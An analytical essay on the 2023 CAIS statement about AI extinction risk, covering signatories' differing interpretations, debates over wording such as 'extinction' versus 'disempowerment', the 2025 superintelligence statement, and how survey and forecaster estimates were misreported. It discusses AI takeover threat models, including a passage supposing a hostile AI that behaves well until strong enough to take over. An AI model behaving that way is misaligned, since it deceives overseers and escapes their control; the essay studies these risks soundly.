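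*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a 2022 paper by Hendrycks and his colleague Mantas Mazeika, listed several hazards that people could survive. In "enfeeblement", people hand over so many tasks to machines that they forget how to run their own affairs. In "value lock-in", the technology makes one powerful group's values permanent. "Eroded epistemics" is the loss of a society's ability to work out what is true and make sensible decisions together. The first two correspond closely to gradual disempowerment and locked-in dystopia. The third is more a route to permanent disaster than a disaster in itself, since a society could recover from temporary confusion.

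A little of this thinking even appeared in press coverage of the statement. TechSpot mentioned that CAIS had compared one of its scenarios to *WALL-E*, the animated film in which people live on a spaceship, overweight and idle, while machines do everything for them. The people in the film are in no immediate danger of extinction.

In June, a few weeks after the statement, CAIS published its fullest account of the risks, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). The paper defined existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity would be unable to recover. It called extinction the most obvious example, but also counted "creating a permanent dystopian society". It sorted the dangers by source: malicious use, competition between companies or countries, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Under malicious use, it discussed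 how someone could use censorship and mass surveillance to "irreversibly concentrate power". Under competition, it discussed how companies might automate so much work that people come to depend on AI systems, and how AI systems might eventually displace humanity.

The June paper came out after the statement, so it can't prove what its writers believed beforehand, though they had presumably been working on it for some time. The 2022 paper leaves less room for doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote the June paper for a wide audience, unlike most of their work, and explained the permanent dystopia in its introduction, so they did not think the idea was too difficult for the public. They left it out of the one-sentence statement but included it in a long paper that far fewer people were going to read.

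The documents that CAIS issued alongside the statement are harder to defend. In the press release, Hendrycks said that the world was grappling with "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment", and must also confront the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence. He may have used "disempowerment" for something modest, such as a worker being managed by an algorithm. But a journalist who read that sentence would have taken disempowerment to be a present harm, and had no reason to think it could be permanent or as serious as extinction.

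The newsletter made the same division. Extinction was one risk, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote, but there were "a variety of others, including misinformation, arbitrary bias, cyberattacks, and weaponization". Humanity could recover from nearly everything on that list. Later in the same issue, in an item about competition, CAIS warned that natural selection would tend to favour "AIs that disempower human beings". Its staff plainly had disempowerment in mind that week, but they didn't mention it when they listed the risks besides extinction.

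CAIS's press release and newsletter also left out the outcomes that people would survive but never recover from. This matters more than the omission from the statement, because readers know that a single sentence has to leave things out. The press release and newsletter had room for another line, and CAIS used it to reassure its loudest critics, who worried about present harms. That was sensible in the circumstances, but it presented the choice as one between extinction and everything that AI was already doing wrong.

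Krueger has since spoken about such outcomes himself. He told the Canadian committee that even if companies keep control of superintelligent AI at first, people should expect "the wholesale replacement of humans with AI throughout society", including the transfer of political power to systems that decide too fast for humans to take part. Krueger (2026) wrote in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that disempowerment and extinction could come quickly or gradually, and cited his joint work on gradual disempowerment. These later remarks may partly reflect a change of mind, but the 2026 essay's title suggests that his priorities hadn't changed much, and he had told the Associated Press on the day of the statement that he saw many ways for things to go badly.

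### Schneier's second thoughts

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement. On 1 June, two days after it came out, he wrote in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that the press coverage had surprised him. He quoted the *New York Times* and BBC headlines, both of which mentioned extinction, and then wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction."

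Schneier read the statement as a comparison when he signed it. He believed that AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, one worth taking seriously but "not something to panic over". At a security conference that spring, he had argued that humanity's power was outgrowing its systems of government, and listed AI with synthetic biology, nuclear weapons and the internet as technologies that could make the consequences catastrophic. With that talk in mind, he put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket" and reasoned that the world could surely put as much effort into AI as it does into future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and said that he should learn not to sign group statements.

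He had been fairly consistent about this. In the same post he quoted his 2018 book, *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, where he wrote that he was "less worried about AI" than about the security of the simpler technologies it grows out of. He did worry about catastrophes involving AI and robots, because they act directly on the physical world and because a single flaw can let an attacker break every device of the same kind. He also agreed with a passage about power-hungry governments using AI to undermine freedom. That fear is much closer to locked-in dystopia than to extinction, although he didn't claim that the loss of freedom would be permanent. He therefore signed a warning about an outcome he didn't believe in, and the public couldn't tell from his signature which outcome he feared.

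Schneier more or less said that he had read the sentence carelessly, but it is easy to read the way he did. It puts the risk of extinction alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", and people have lived through many pandemics. Someone who reads quickly and judges the scale of the danger by that comparison will picture something like COVID-19, perhaps worse. The editors went by the word "extinction" and pictured the end of the species, as most of their readers presumably did.

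### How much a signature proves

Read literally, the sentence commits a signatory only to the claims that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing it should be a global priority. It gives no probability, so a person who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign in good faith. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to eight million expected deaths, slightly more than the seven million or so that governments have officially attributed to COVID-19. A person who put it at 50% could sign too, though they might find the comparison with pandemics much too mild. Few views ruled out signing in good faith, but putting the risk at about zero, as Schneier apparently did, was one of them.

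A signature doesn't show how the signatory expected extinction to happen, either. Krueger was thinking of AI systems that get out of control, and *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) objected that the statement implied "an autonomous rogue agent". But the wording would also suit someone who feared only that terrorists might use a chatbot to help build a virus.

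The sentence also doesn't compare extinction with outcomes that people would survive. A signatory could think permanent dictatorship both more likely and worse, and still sign. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that all 350 signatories considered extinction the main danger.

The company leaders' signatures also raise the question of whether they were sincere. The statement asked nothing of them, and some critics thought that such warnings worked as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very capable. But telling the world that your industry could kill everybody isn't obviously good for business, and opponents can quote it for years. A chief executive's signature is probably decent evidence that he was willing to admit the risk in public, but it's poor evidence that he would give anything up to reduce it.

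Other signatories gave reasons that had little to do with extinction. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had warned about global warming in 1989, told the Associated Press that the world had failed to heed those early warnings, and that with AI it would be wiser to think before everything was settled. This reason for early caution applies to any powerful technology, and would have supported a statement about lost control or permanent tyranny equally well.

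One disavowal among more than 350 signatures doesn't show that misreadings were common. But a signatory who had misread the sentence had little to gain from announcing it, so others may have misread it as Schneier did and kept quiet. CAIS could have found out by asking all the signatories for a rough probability and the outcomes they had in mind. Instead, it published a list of names and job titles. A longer form would have given people the kind of small details that Hendrycks expected them to object to.

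## Was there a good case for saying extinction instead of something broader?

CAIS had a reason to use the word "extinction" in 2023, because talking about everyone dying was taboo, but that doesn't mean the word suited a public warning. Researchers had argued for years about whether it did, mostly in papers and forum threads that few outsiders read. Those who preferred "extinction" thought that people understand it, that nearly everyone wants to avoid it, and that it is hard to water down. The word is also short.

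A writer who wants to cover more than extinction can use a wider label, such as "existential risk" or "catastrophe", or can keep "extinction" and name a second outcome beside it. Most of the arguments for saying only "extinction" are much stronger against the wider label than against naming a second outcome.

### Everyone knows what extinction means

In their 2020 survey of research that might help humanity survive AI, Critch and Krueger chose to focus on human extinction rather than global catastrophes in general for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". They thought computer scientists would make more progress by discussing one definite outcome they all considered important.

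Focusing on extinction helped Critch and Krueger define their terms. They called an AI system "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and nobody could stop it. They then had to decide when a prepotent system counts as misaligned, which usually means that it doesn't act on human values. People disagree about values, so that question could have taken up the rest of the paper. Critch and Krueger used survival as the test instead, calling a prepotent system misaligned if humans can't stay alive in the conditions it creates. That test is fairly easy to apply, but a system that took over the planet and kept everyone alive in cages would not count as misaligned. They accepted that work less focused on survival might need a different test.

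Critch defended the choice of "extinction" in a September 2020 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute. He imagined many people using many AI systems, with some people getting rich very fast and others getting poor. He argued that people could debate at length whether those systems were aligned with humanity, but not whether they had led to human extinction. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post by jbkjr, quotes the interview at length.

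"Existential" is much less clear than "extinction". A journalist might call streaming an existential threat to cinemas, meaning that they could close. Even people who discuss existential risk out of interest confuse the term, so newspaper readers have little chance of understanding it correctly. Guthmann (2022), in *We Should Give Extinction Risk an Acronym*, complained on a forum for people interested in these risks that they write "x-risk", short for "existential risk", when they mean only extinction. Greg Colbourn recommended in a reply that x-risk "should remain as meaning extinction risk", then added a correction admitting to having fallen for "the original confusion".

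But "extinction" is also ambiguous, because its meaning depends on who counts as human. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that Bostrom and others define humanity so broadly that an AI might belong to it. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, have used "human" for both *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. If human extinction means that humans once existed and no longer do, then under these definitions a superintelligent AI could kill all eight billion people without causing human extinction, as long as the AI itself counted as human. Torres says this would be more like genocide than "omnicide", the murder of everyone.

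Of two people who want to avoid human extinction, one may want *Homo sapiens* to survive while the other is working to replace it with something better. Krueger told the Canadian committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some of the people building advanced AI "want to usher in this new species". Such a person could have sincerely signed the CAIS statement, especially since it refers to "extinction from AI" and doesn't include the word "human".

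In another odd case, Torres imagines an AI that uses good philosophical arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, so that the species dies out over 120 years. Critch and Krueger noted that readers might sometimes need to read "human extinction" in their paper as "involuntary human extinction". They also left open whether humanity would be extinct if no biological people remained but computer copies of human minds kept running.

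I doubt this ambiguity would trouble an ordinary reader, who takes extinction to mean that everyone dies. It does more harm in a list of signatures, because CAIS wanted the list to show experts what other experts feared. Yudkowsky's phrase, "literally everyone on Earth will die", doesn't have this ambiguity.

Clarity is also a poor reason for not naming a second outcome. "Permanent dictatorship" is less precise than "extinction" but nearly as easy to understand. "Pandemic" and "nuclear war" aren't precise either, and CAIS used both in the same sentence as "extinction".

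### Nearly everyone opposes being killed

Critch and Krueger's other reason for focusing on extinction was that people could agree it should be avoided. Torres's survey of the philosophy of extinction supports them, because it shows that people can disagree a great deal about extinction and still oppose a disaster that kills everyone.

Imagine a catastrophe in which more people die every day until nobody is left. Nearly all philosophers would say it gets worse with each death, but they disagree about what happens when the last person dies. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing more is lost at that point, because extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths along the way. Torres holds such a view. On further-loss views, such as Parfit's, things suddenly become much worse, because the whole human future is gone. Pro-extinctionists think things get better, since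 nobody is left to suffer or damage the environment.

Most people who favor human extinction still object to killing people to bring it about. The philosopher David Benatar, who believes that it is always a harm to be born, would accept extinction only if people brought it about by choosing not to have children. There are exceptions, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has urged radicals to wipe out humanity with engineered germs, but a warning can succeed without their support.

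There is far less agreement about "lost potential." Cremer and Kemp objected that many people would refuse to treat a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress as comparable to a nuclear war that soon ended the species. They want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which kinds of society are good, and a warning that mentions only extinction keeps the two separate.

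The forum post *Why say ‘longtermism’ and not just ‘extinction risk’?* makes the same case from a conversation in which MacAskill defended longtermism to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen questioned whether judging actions by their consequences still works for enormous populations, and whether it can account for the value of something like arts funding. The post argues that none of his doubts would have come up if MacAskill had defended only the aim of reducing the risk of extinction.

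One commenter replied with some algebra. Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives, *S* the value of the future if it does, and *D* the value of the future if it doesn't. The expected value of the future is then

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*D*

Raising *p* helps only if *S* is greater than *D*, so survival would be bad if the future were horrible enough. Even if the future looks good, its quality matters a lot. If *p* is 0.9, *S* is 100 and *D* is 0, one extra percentage point of survival adds 1 to the expected value, and making the surviving future 1% better adds 0.9. Someone who fears extinction mainly because the future would be lost therefore has nearly as much reason to care how good that future is.

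People who have never thought about the far future also don't want to live under a permanent tyranny, or to be kept alive but powerless after AI systems take over. They can reject both without a theory of humanity's potential. So the appeal to common ground is a weak reason to leave dictatorship or AI takeover out of a public warning, though it is a good reason to leave out permanent stagnation, because people disagree about whether that would be so bad.

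A defender of "extinction" could answer that people who agree in condemning tyranny still argue about which governments are tyrannical, but a warning about AI wouldn't have to name any governments. According to jbkjr, Critch worried instead that people who work on these other outcomes would be divided over whether those outcomes are "worse than extinction". A short warning can avoid ranking them. CAIS put extinction "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, though hardly anyone thinks a typical pandemic is as bad as human extinction.

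### Softer words change their meaning

Researchers who feared extinction had already tried a gentler term, "AI safety", and it had caused trouble. In the same 2020 interview, Critch recalled that "AI safety" became respectable around 2015 and 2016, helped by Stuart Russell's research agenda and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. People who cared about extinction then used the term as a euphemism for preventing it. Critch wasn't sure this had been a mistake, because it was hard at the time to talk about bad outcomes from AI at all.

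But "safety" ordinarily means preventing accidents, and other researchers used it that way. By 2020, Critch had heard many people say that navigation for self-driving cars was "not really AI safety". They meant that it didn't help prevent extinction, but the remark sounded absurd to anyone else, since a car that crashes is unsafe. He proposed "existential safety" for the prevention of extinction and "societal-scale risks" for the other large dangers. The second phrase appeared three years later in the CAIS statement, where it describes pandemics and nuclear war.

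The word "catastrophic" has since caused a similar dispute. In forum debates, critics accused Anthropic of using it evasively, since it could also describe a bank losing $500 million. Others defended it because it sounded more plausible and avoided an argument about whether literally everyone would die. One defender added that an AI unable to cause a lesser catastrophe probably couldn't end the world either, so much the same safety work would address both. The same person admitted that a hostile AI might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, with no smaller catastrophe first, but still thought that focusing on catastrophes would lead to the right work. A critic tentatively replied that an AI able to overthrow a civilisation may be different in kind from one that only causes it trouble.

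The complaint about Anthropic is now partly out of date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, has said publicly that "AI could kill all humans". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called this sort of rhetoric from the company's engineers "deranged" and objected that Hubinger was talking about one specific type of system, not AI in general. Newport was angry, but he didn't mistake the warning for one about lesser harms such as car crashes, and blunt wording does protect a warning from that kind of misunderstanding.

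Naming only extinction can also make the warning too narrow. The critics who objected to the word "catastrophic" complained that Anthropic avoided talking about extinction *or disempowerment*. They wanted the company to speak plainly about both, so their complaint doesn't support naming extinction alone.

*Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* described existential risk as involving "the death of everyone". In a December 2023 comment on the article, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked its author not to "fixate on literally everyone dying", because it was unclear whether an AI takeover would kill everyone. He wished for a short term that would cover both the deaths of more than a billion people and humanity's loss of control over the future.

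Nobody in the discussion found a good broader term. Someone suggested "existential catastrophe", which doesn't quite fit, since humanity might recover from losing an eighth of its population. The same person offered "doom" but thought it didn't sound serious enough. Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, sometimes said "extinction-level" to people who didn't know the technical meaning of "existential", which suggests that people may stretch even "extinction" when they need a broader term.

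Speaking only of extinction also makes a warning easy to rebut, because a sceptic need only show that a few million people would probably survive. That may reassure the audience even though nobody has explained why AI systems wouldn't end up in charge.

### How many more words would it have taken?

Hendrycks had good reasons for wanting a short statement, but a sentence can name a second outcome and still be short. The table shows how long the CAIS sentence would be with other phrases in place of "the risk of extinction". The last phrase in the table comes from a 2022 survey of AI researchers.

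| Wording after "Mitigating" | Words in the whole sentence | Permanent losses that people survive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| the risk of extinction | 22 | None | Omits every such loss |
| existential risk | 20 | All | Few readers know the technical meaning |
| global catastrophic risk | 21 | Some | Also covers disasters from which humanity recovers |
| the risk of extinction or permanent dictatorship | 25 | Dictatorship | Omits an AI takeover with survivors |
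| the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control | 27 | AI takeover and gradual disempowerment | Doesn't make clear who loses control of what |
| the risk of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 28 | Most, but not stagnation | "Disempowerment" is jargon |

Two of the broader wordings are shorter than the original, and the public may like one of them. In a comment on Scott Alexander's post *Long-termism vs. Existential Risk*, MacAskill reported that "global catastrophic risk" had done better than "existential risk" in message tests, and Rethink Priorities' *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* also found the phrase relatively well liked. But it has much the same weakness as "catastrophic".

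Brevity is a better argument for "extinction" when combined with clarity. "Extinction" is the only single word here that is short, serious and familiar. A writer who insists on one word probably has to choose it, but one who can spare three to six more words does not. Even the 28-word version is short enough for a prime minister to read aloud. That version is uglier, though. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" comes from a survey question and sounds like one, and most people would remember only the first half of the sentence.

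### The Statement on Superintelligence

CAIS could also have kept the sentence as it was and named the other outcomes in the preamble. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, did something like this on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The call is 30 words long and mentions no outcomes. A single sentence in the 90-word preamble lists the dangers. It starts with economic obsolescence and disempowerment, moves on to lost freedom, dignity and control, and ends with threats to national security and "even potential human extinction".

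The institute had clearly studied the earlier statement, since both preambles introduce a "succinct statement" meant to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who share a view. But the 78-word preamble from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) named no specific danger. It referred twice to "some of advanced AI's most severe risks". CAIS could have replaced one of those mentions with "extinction, permanent dictatorship or losing control to AI", which names three outcomes with only one more word, and left the famous sentence unchanged.

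The 2025 list has its own faults. It doesn't distinguish permanent losses from temporary ones, so a reader can't tell whether "losses of freedom" would last a decade or forever. The word "even" presents extinction as the most extreme outcome, as it did in *Managing AI Risks*, and makes the other dangers look like milder steps towards it. Still, everyone who read the page saw disempowerment and lost freedom listed as dangers.

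The Daily Beast counted more than 2,000 signatories to the institute's petition on the first day, and the total later passed 70,000, including 5,000 from a copy run by the campaign group Ekō. That total is hard to compare with the 350 names collected by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), because CAIS wanted experts and public figures and confirmed each signature, while the institute invited the public to sign. The variety of the signatories is more informative. They included Bengio, Hinton, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

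The signatories had different reasons for signing. The institute's press release, which it republished as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes eleven signatories from outside the institute. Only two, Stuart Russell and the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, mention extinction, while five talk about control. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was concerned with dignity and justice, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and sell advertisements. His complaint would not have fit well in CAIS's statement, which was about extinction. This range of reasons is decent evidence that a wider list of dangers can keep a wide coalition together, though the signatories may have cared more about the ban than about the list.

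The main objections to the 2025 statement, which the blogger Zvi collected in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, were about the prohibition. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thought that enforcing it might require a dangerous concentration of global power, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Neither seems to have attacked the list of outcomes. Nate Soares, who has argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, signed the statement even though he would have written a different one. Hendrycks had feared that people would object to small details, but in 2025 at least some people did not.

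The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in 2023, but none of them is among the notable signatories in the 2025 press release. CAIS had asked them to agree that a risk deserved priority, while the institute was asking them to stop building what they were trying to build, so the longer list of dangers shouldn't be blamed for their absence.

Press coverage emphasized different parts of the statement. The Daily Beast's headline, *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, used only the last item on the list. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the famous names and the ban. In coverage quoted in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, a commentator called "controllable" the key word. Three examples can't show what most of the press did, but the Daily Beast's headline suggests that editors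 who want to lead with extinction will do so even when it is one item in a list. If so, CAIS could have named other outcomes in 2023 without losing its headlines, though it might have gained little by naming them, except with people who read past the headline.

The later statement can't show what would have worked in 2023. It had a different demand, more famous signatories and an audience that had heard about AI risk for two more years. By then "extinction" was no longer taboo, probably in part because of CAIS's own statement. Campaigners were also looking for other messages. A few weeks later, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that talk of existential risk had failed to mobilise the public for long. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", which it introduced with a warning about replacing people and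 "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

### What the arguments support

Clarity and moral agreement are good reasons to prefer "extinction" to "existential risk" or "lost potential" when speaking to the public. The history of "AI safety" is a good reason to prefer it to "catastrophe". But these are weak reasons to prefer it to "extinction or permanent dictatorship", which is also blunt and widely condemned, and only slightly less clear. Brevity is a reason to keep a warning short, but it doesn't favor naming one danger over another.

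The best remaining defence of naming only extinction is that CAIS wanted to show how many experts feared it. That is a reasonable case for a narrow sentence, but it doesn't apply to the preamble, which wasn't needed to count those experts.

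## How did forecasts that included survival come to be reported as odds of extinction?

The CAIS statement called extinction from AI a risk but put no probability on it. People who wanted a number in 2023 mostly took one from a survey of AI researchers or from a prominent researcher's own guess. Many of these estimates also counted outcomes in which people survive, but the public often took them to be the odds that everyone would die.

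### The question behind the numbers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. In the summer of 2022, the group wrote to about 4,300 people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 replied. The group asked them to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answer for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%.

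"Extremely bad" could mean many things, so to find out what respondents had in mind, AI Impacts asked some of them how likely they thought progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It asked others about the chance of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. The median answers were 5% and 10%. AI Impacts guessed from these answers, in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, that many of the "extremely bad" futures were disasters on the level of extinction.

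Joining extinction and disempowerment made sense because AI Impacts wanted to know how severe a disaster the researchers were imagining, and disempowerment that is "similarly permanent and severe" is about as bad as extinction. The group wasn't trying to find out whether anyone would be alive afterwards, so that can't be determined from the answers.

AI Impacts repeated both questions in October 2023 in a survey of 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, and added a version that covered only the next hundred years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) sets the two years' results side by side. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) gives the share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

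| Cause named in the question | Time limit | 2022: people, median, mean | 2023: people, median, mean | Share giving 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | None | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | Not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% | 41% |

In both years, the question about losing control got higher answers than the general one. It should have got lower ones, since any disaster that follows from failing to control AI is also a disaster that AI advances cause. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise, because different people had answered each version, or that the more specific story might have seemed more likely. Noise was a poor explanation for the 2023 gap, because with groups of that size, chance alone would produce such a difference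 between the means less than one time in a hundred.

Every version of the question asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so nobody was asked about extinction alone. Extinction can't be more likely than "extinction or disempowerment", so if respondents were consistent, their median for extinction alone would have been at most 5%. It might have been 4% or 0.4%.

Guessing which would be risky, because small changes of wording can move forecasts a long way. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better than people, the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047, but only by 2116 when they asked about every *occupation*. They also cite a survey of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the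 odds of some other unlikely events.

The 2023 survey covered tyranny in a separate question, but that question measured concern rather than probability. 1,345 people rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, the same share as for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. But a scenario can worry people because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the question didn't ask whether the rulers would stay in power forever, so journalists couldn't get a percentage chance of permanent dictatorship from the answers.

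### How "disempowerment" dropped out

AI Impacts was one of the first to shorten the question. In August 2022, its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* compared the median probability of "x-risk from humans failing to control AI" with that of "human extinction from AI in general", although both questions named the same outcome. The full wording was in the footnotes, and a reader objected in the comments. The 2025 journal article still has a section headed "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", though its abstract uses the more careful phrase "outcomes as bad as human extinction".

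The shortened version reached a far larger audience in March 2023 through "The AI Dilemma", a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for criticizing social media. Near the start, they told the audience that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because we can't control AI. They compared this to boarding a plane after half of its engineers had warned of a 10% chance that everyone on board would die.

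Critics of the claim mostly attacked the sample, because only 162 people had answered the question about control. But AI Impacts had chosen those people at random from its respondents, which gives a margin of error of about eight points either way, and in 2023 the share was 51% of 661 people. A more serious worry is that most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted never replied. AI Impacts responded in its October 2025 *FAQ* on methods that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Some bias could remain. The claim's "half" and "10%" have held up fairly well, but the survey doesn't support "go extinct".

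Later that month, Harris and Raskin wrote an essay for the *New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. This time they included the missing words, in parentheses after "human extinction". But they opened with the plane comparison, which left out the possibility that people survive under someone else's control, because nobody survives a crash of that kind.

The pattern repeated in January 2024, when the results of the larger survey came out. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* began by saying that AI might "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This left out disempowerment and also mixed up two questions, since the one about control had a median of 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* said the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. It was sceptical of the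 survey, but it too called this "the sobering finding" of the paper, although the survey had not asked about extinction alone.

Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, and as of October 2025 the AI Impacts page listed its results as coming "soon". Others have since reused the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from attendees before a Harvard event on existential risk. Their version of the question still combined extinction with severe disempowerment, but it added a note about "unimpeded" development. Because of that change, and because the attendees had chosen to come, the figure doesn't show that researchers' estimates have tripled.

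### Paul Christiano's 46%

Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), did publish separate numbers. He posted his probabilities in April 2023, a month before the CAIS statement, partly because people had misunderstood some figures he gave on a podcast. He began by distinguishing between dying and having a bad future, and wrote that there was a good chance of bad futures without extinction.

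Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of a 15% chance that human-built AI systems would take over and a 7% chance that they wouldn't but would build smarter ones that did. He thought a takeover wouldn't necessarily kill anyone or even be terrible, though he expected it to be pretty bad.

He estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those percentage points. The other 9 came from causes such as more destructive wars or terrorism during a period of very rapid change.

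His largest number, 46%, was the chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up" its future within the same ten years. He got it by adding the 22 points for takeover, the 9 points for mass death without a takeover, and another 15 for everything else, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. The 46 points can be divided according to whether most people are still alive:

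| What happens within ten years of powerful AI | Points | Most people alive? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11 | No |
| AI takeover, and most people live | 11 | Yes |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9 | No |
| The future is ruined in some other way | 15 | Yes |

So about 26 of the 46 points are for futures in which most people are alive. The share without extinction must be larger still. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, so the 20 points for mass death include disasters that leave millions or even billions of survivors. He admitted that he had been imprecise in treating the 9 points of deaths without a takeover as extinction.

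The ten-year limit, however, can make the table understate eventual deaths. If AI systems took over, kept people alive for fifteen years and then killed them, the table would count those people as alive. As one commenter pointed out, the chance that a takeover would eventually kill most people could therefore be higher than 11 points out of 22 suggests. The ten years start when powerful AI arrives, not in 2023.

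Christiano told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. The numbers are therefore too rough to distinguish 26 from 20 or 30. The general pattern deserves more weight, because he gave a reason for it. He thought the world was "reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures". Another commenter with similar numbers thought that in about half of the takeovers they could picture, many people would lead fairly reasonable lives.

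Later reports left out much of this detail. The following week, a headline in the *Independent* gave Christiano's view as a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". Two years later, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reported that the 2023 survey had found a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within a hundred years, and that individual estimates ranged from nearly zero to near certainty. It listed Christiano's estimate as 46%. That is more than twice the probability he gave for most people dying, though a reader would naturally take it as his probability of extinction. The paper later warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general, but it doesn't explain which of these each number on the list refers to.

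### Why forecasters prefer an outcome they can count

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting tournament run in 2022, avoided this confusion. Its organisers, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, published the results in July 2023. They asked about extinction separately and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. That definition is a little wider than extinction, since 4,000 survivors might one day repopulate the Earth, but the forecasters could tell what they were forecasting.

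The participants included superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while AI experts gave 3% and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. Different people answered the hundred-year question, in a different year and after a different amount of discussion, and the uncertainty range around the AI experts' median runs from about 0.5% to 10%. The difference between their 3% and the 5% from the hundred-year question therefore can't simply be attributed to disempowerment.

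The head count makes the question easy to settle, because someone in 2101 can check whether at least 5,000 people are alive and then score each forecast. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% scores 0.000014 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The superforecasters and the AI experts would therefore get almost the same score, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to score them. The head count is mainly useful before then, because two people who answer 1% and 10% can be sure that they disagree about the same event.

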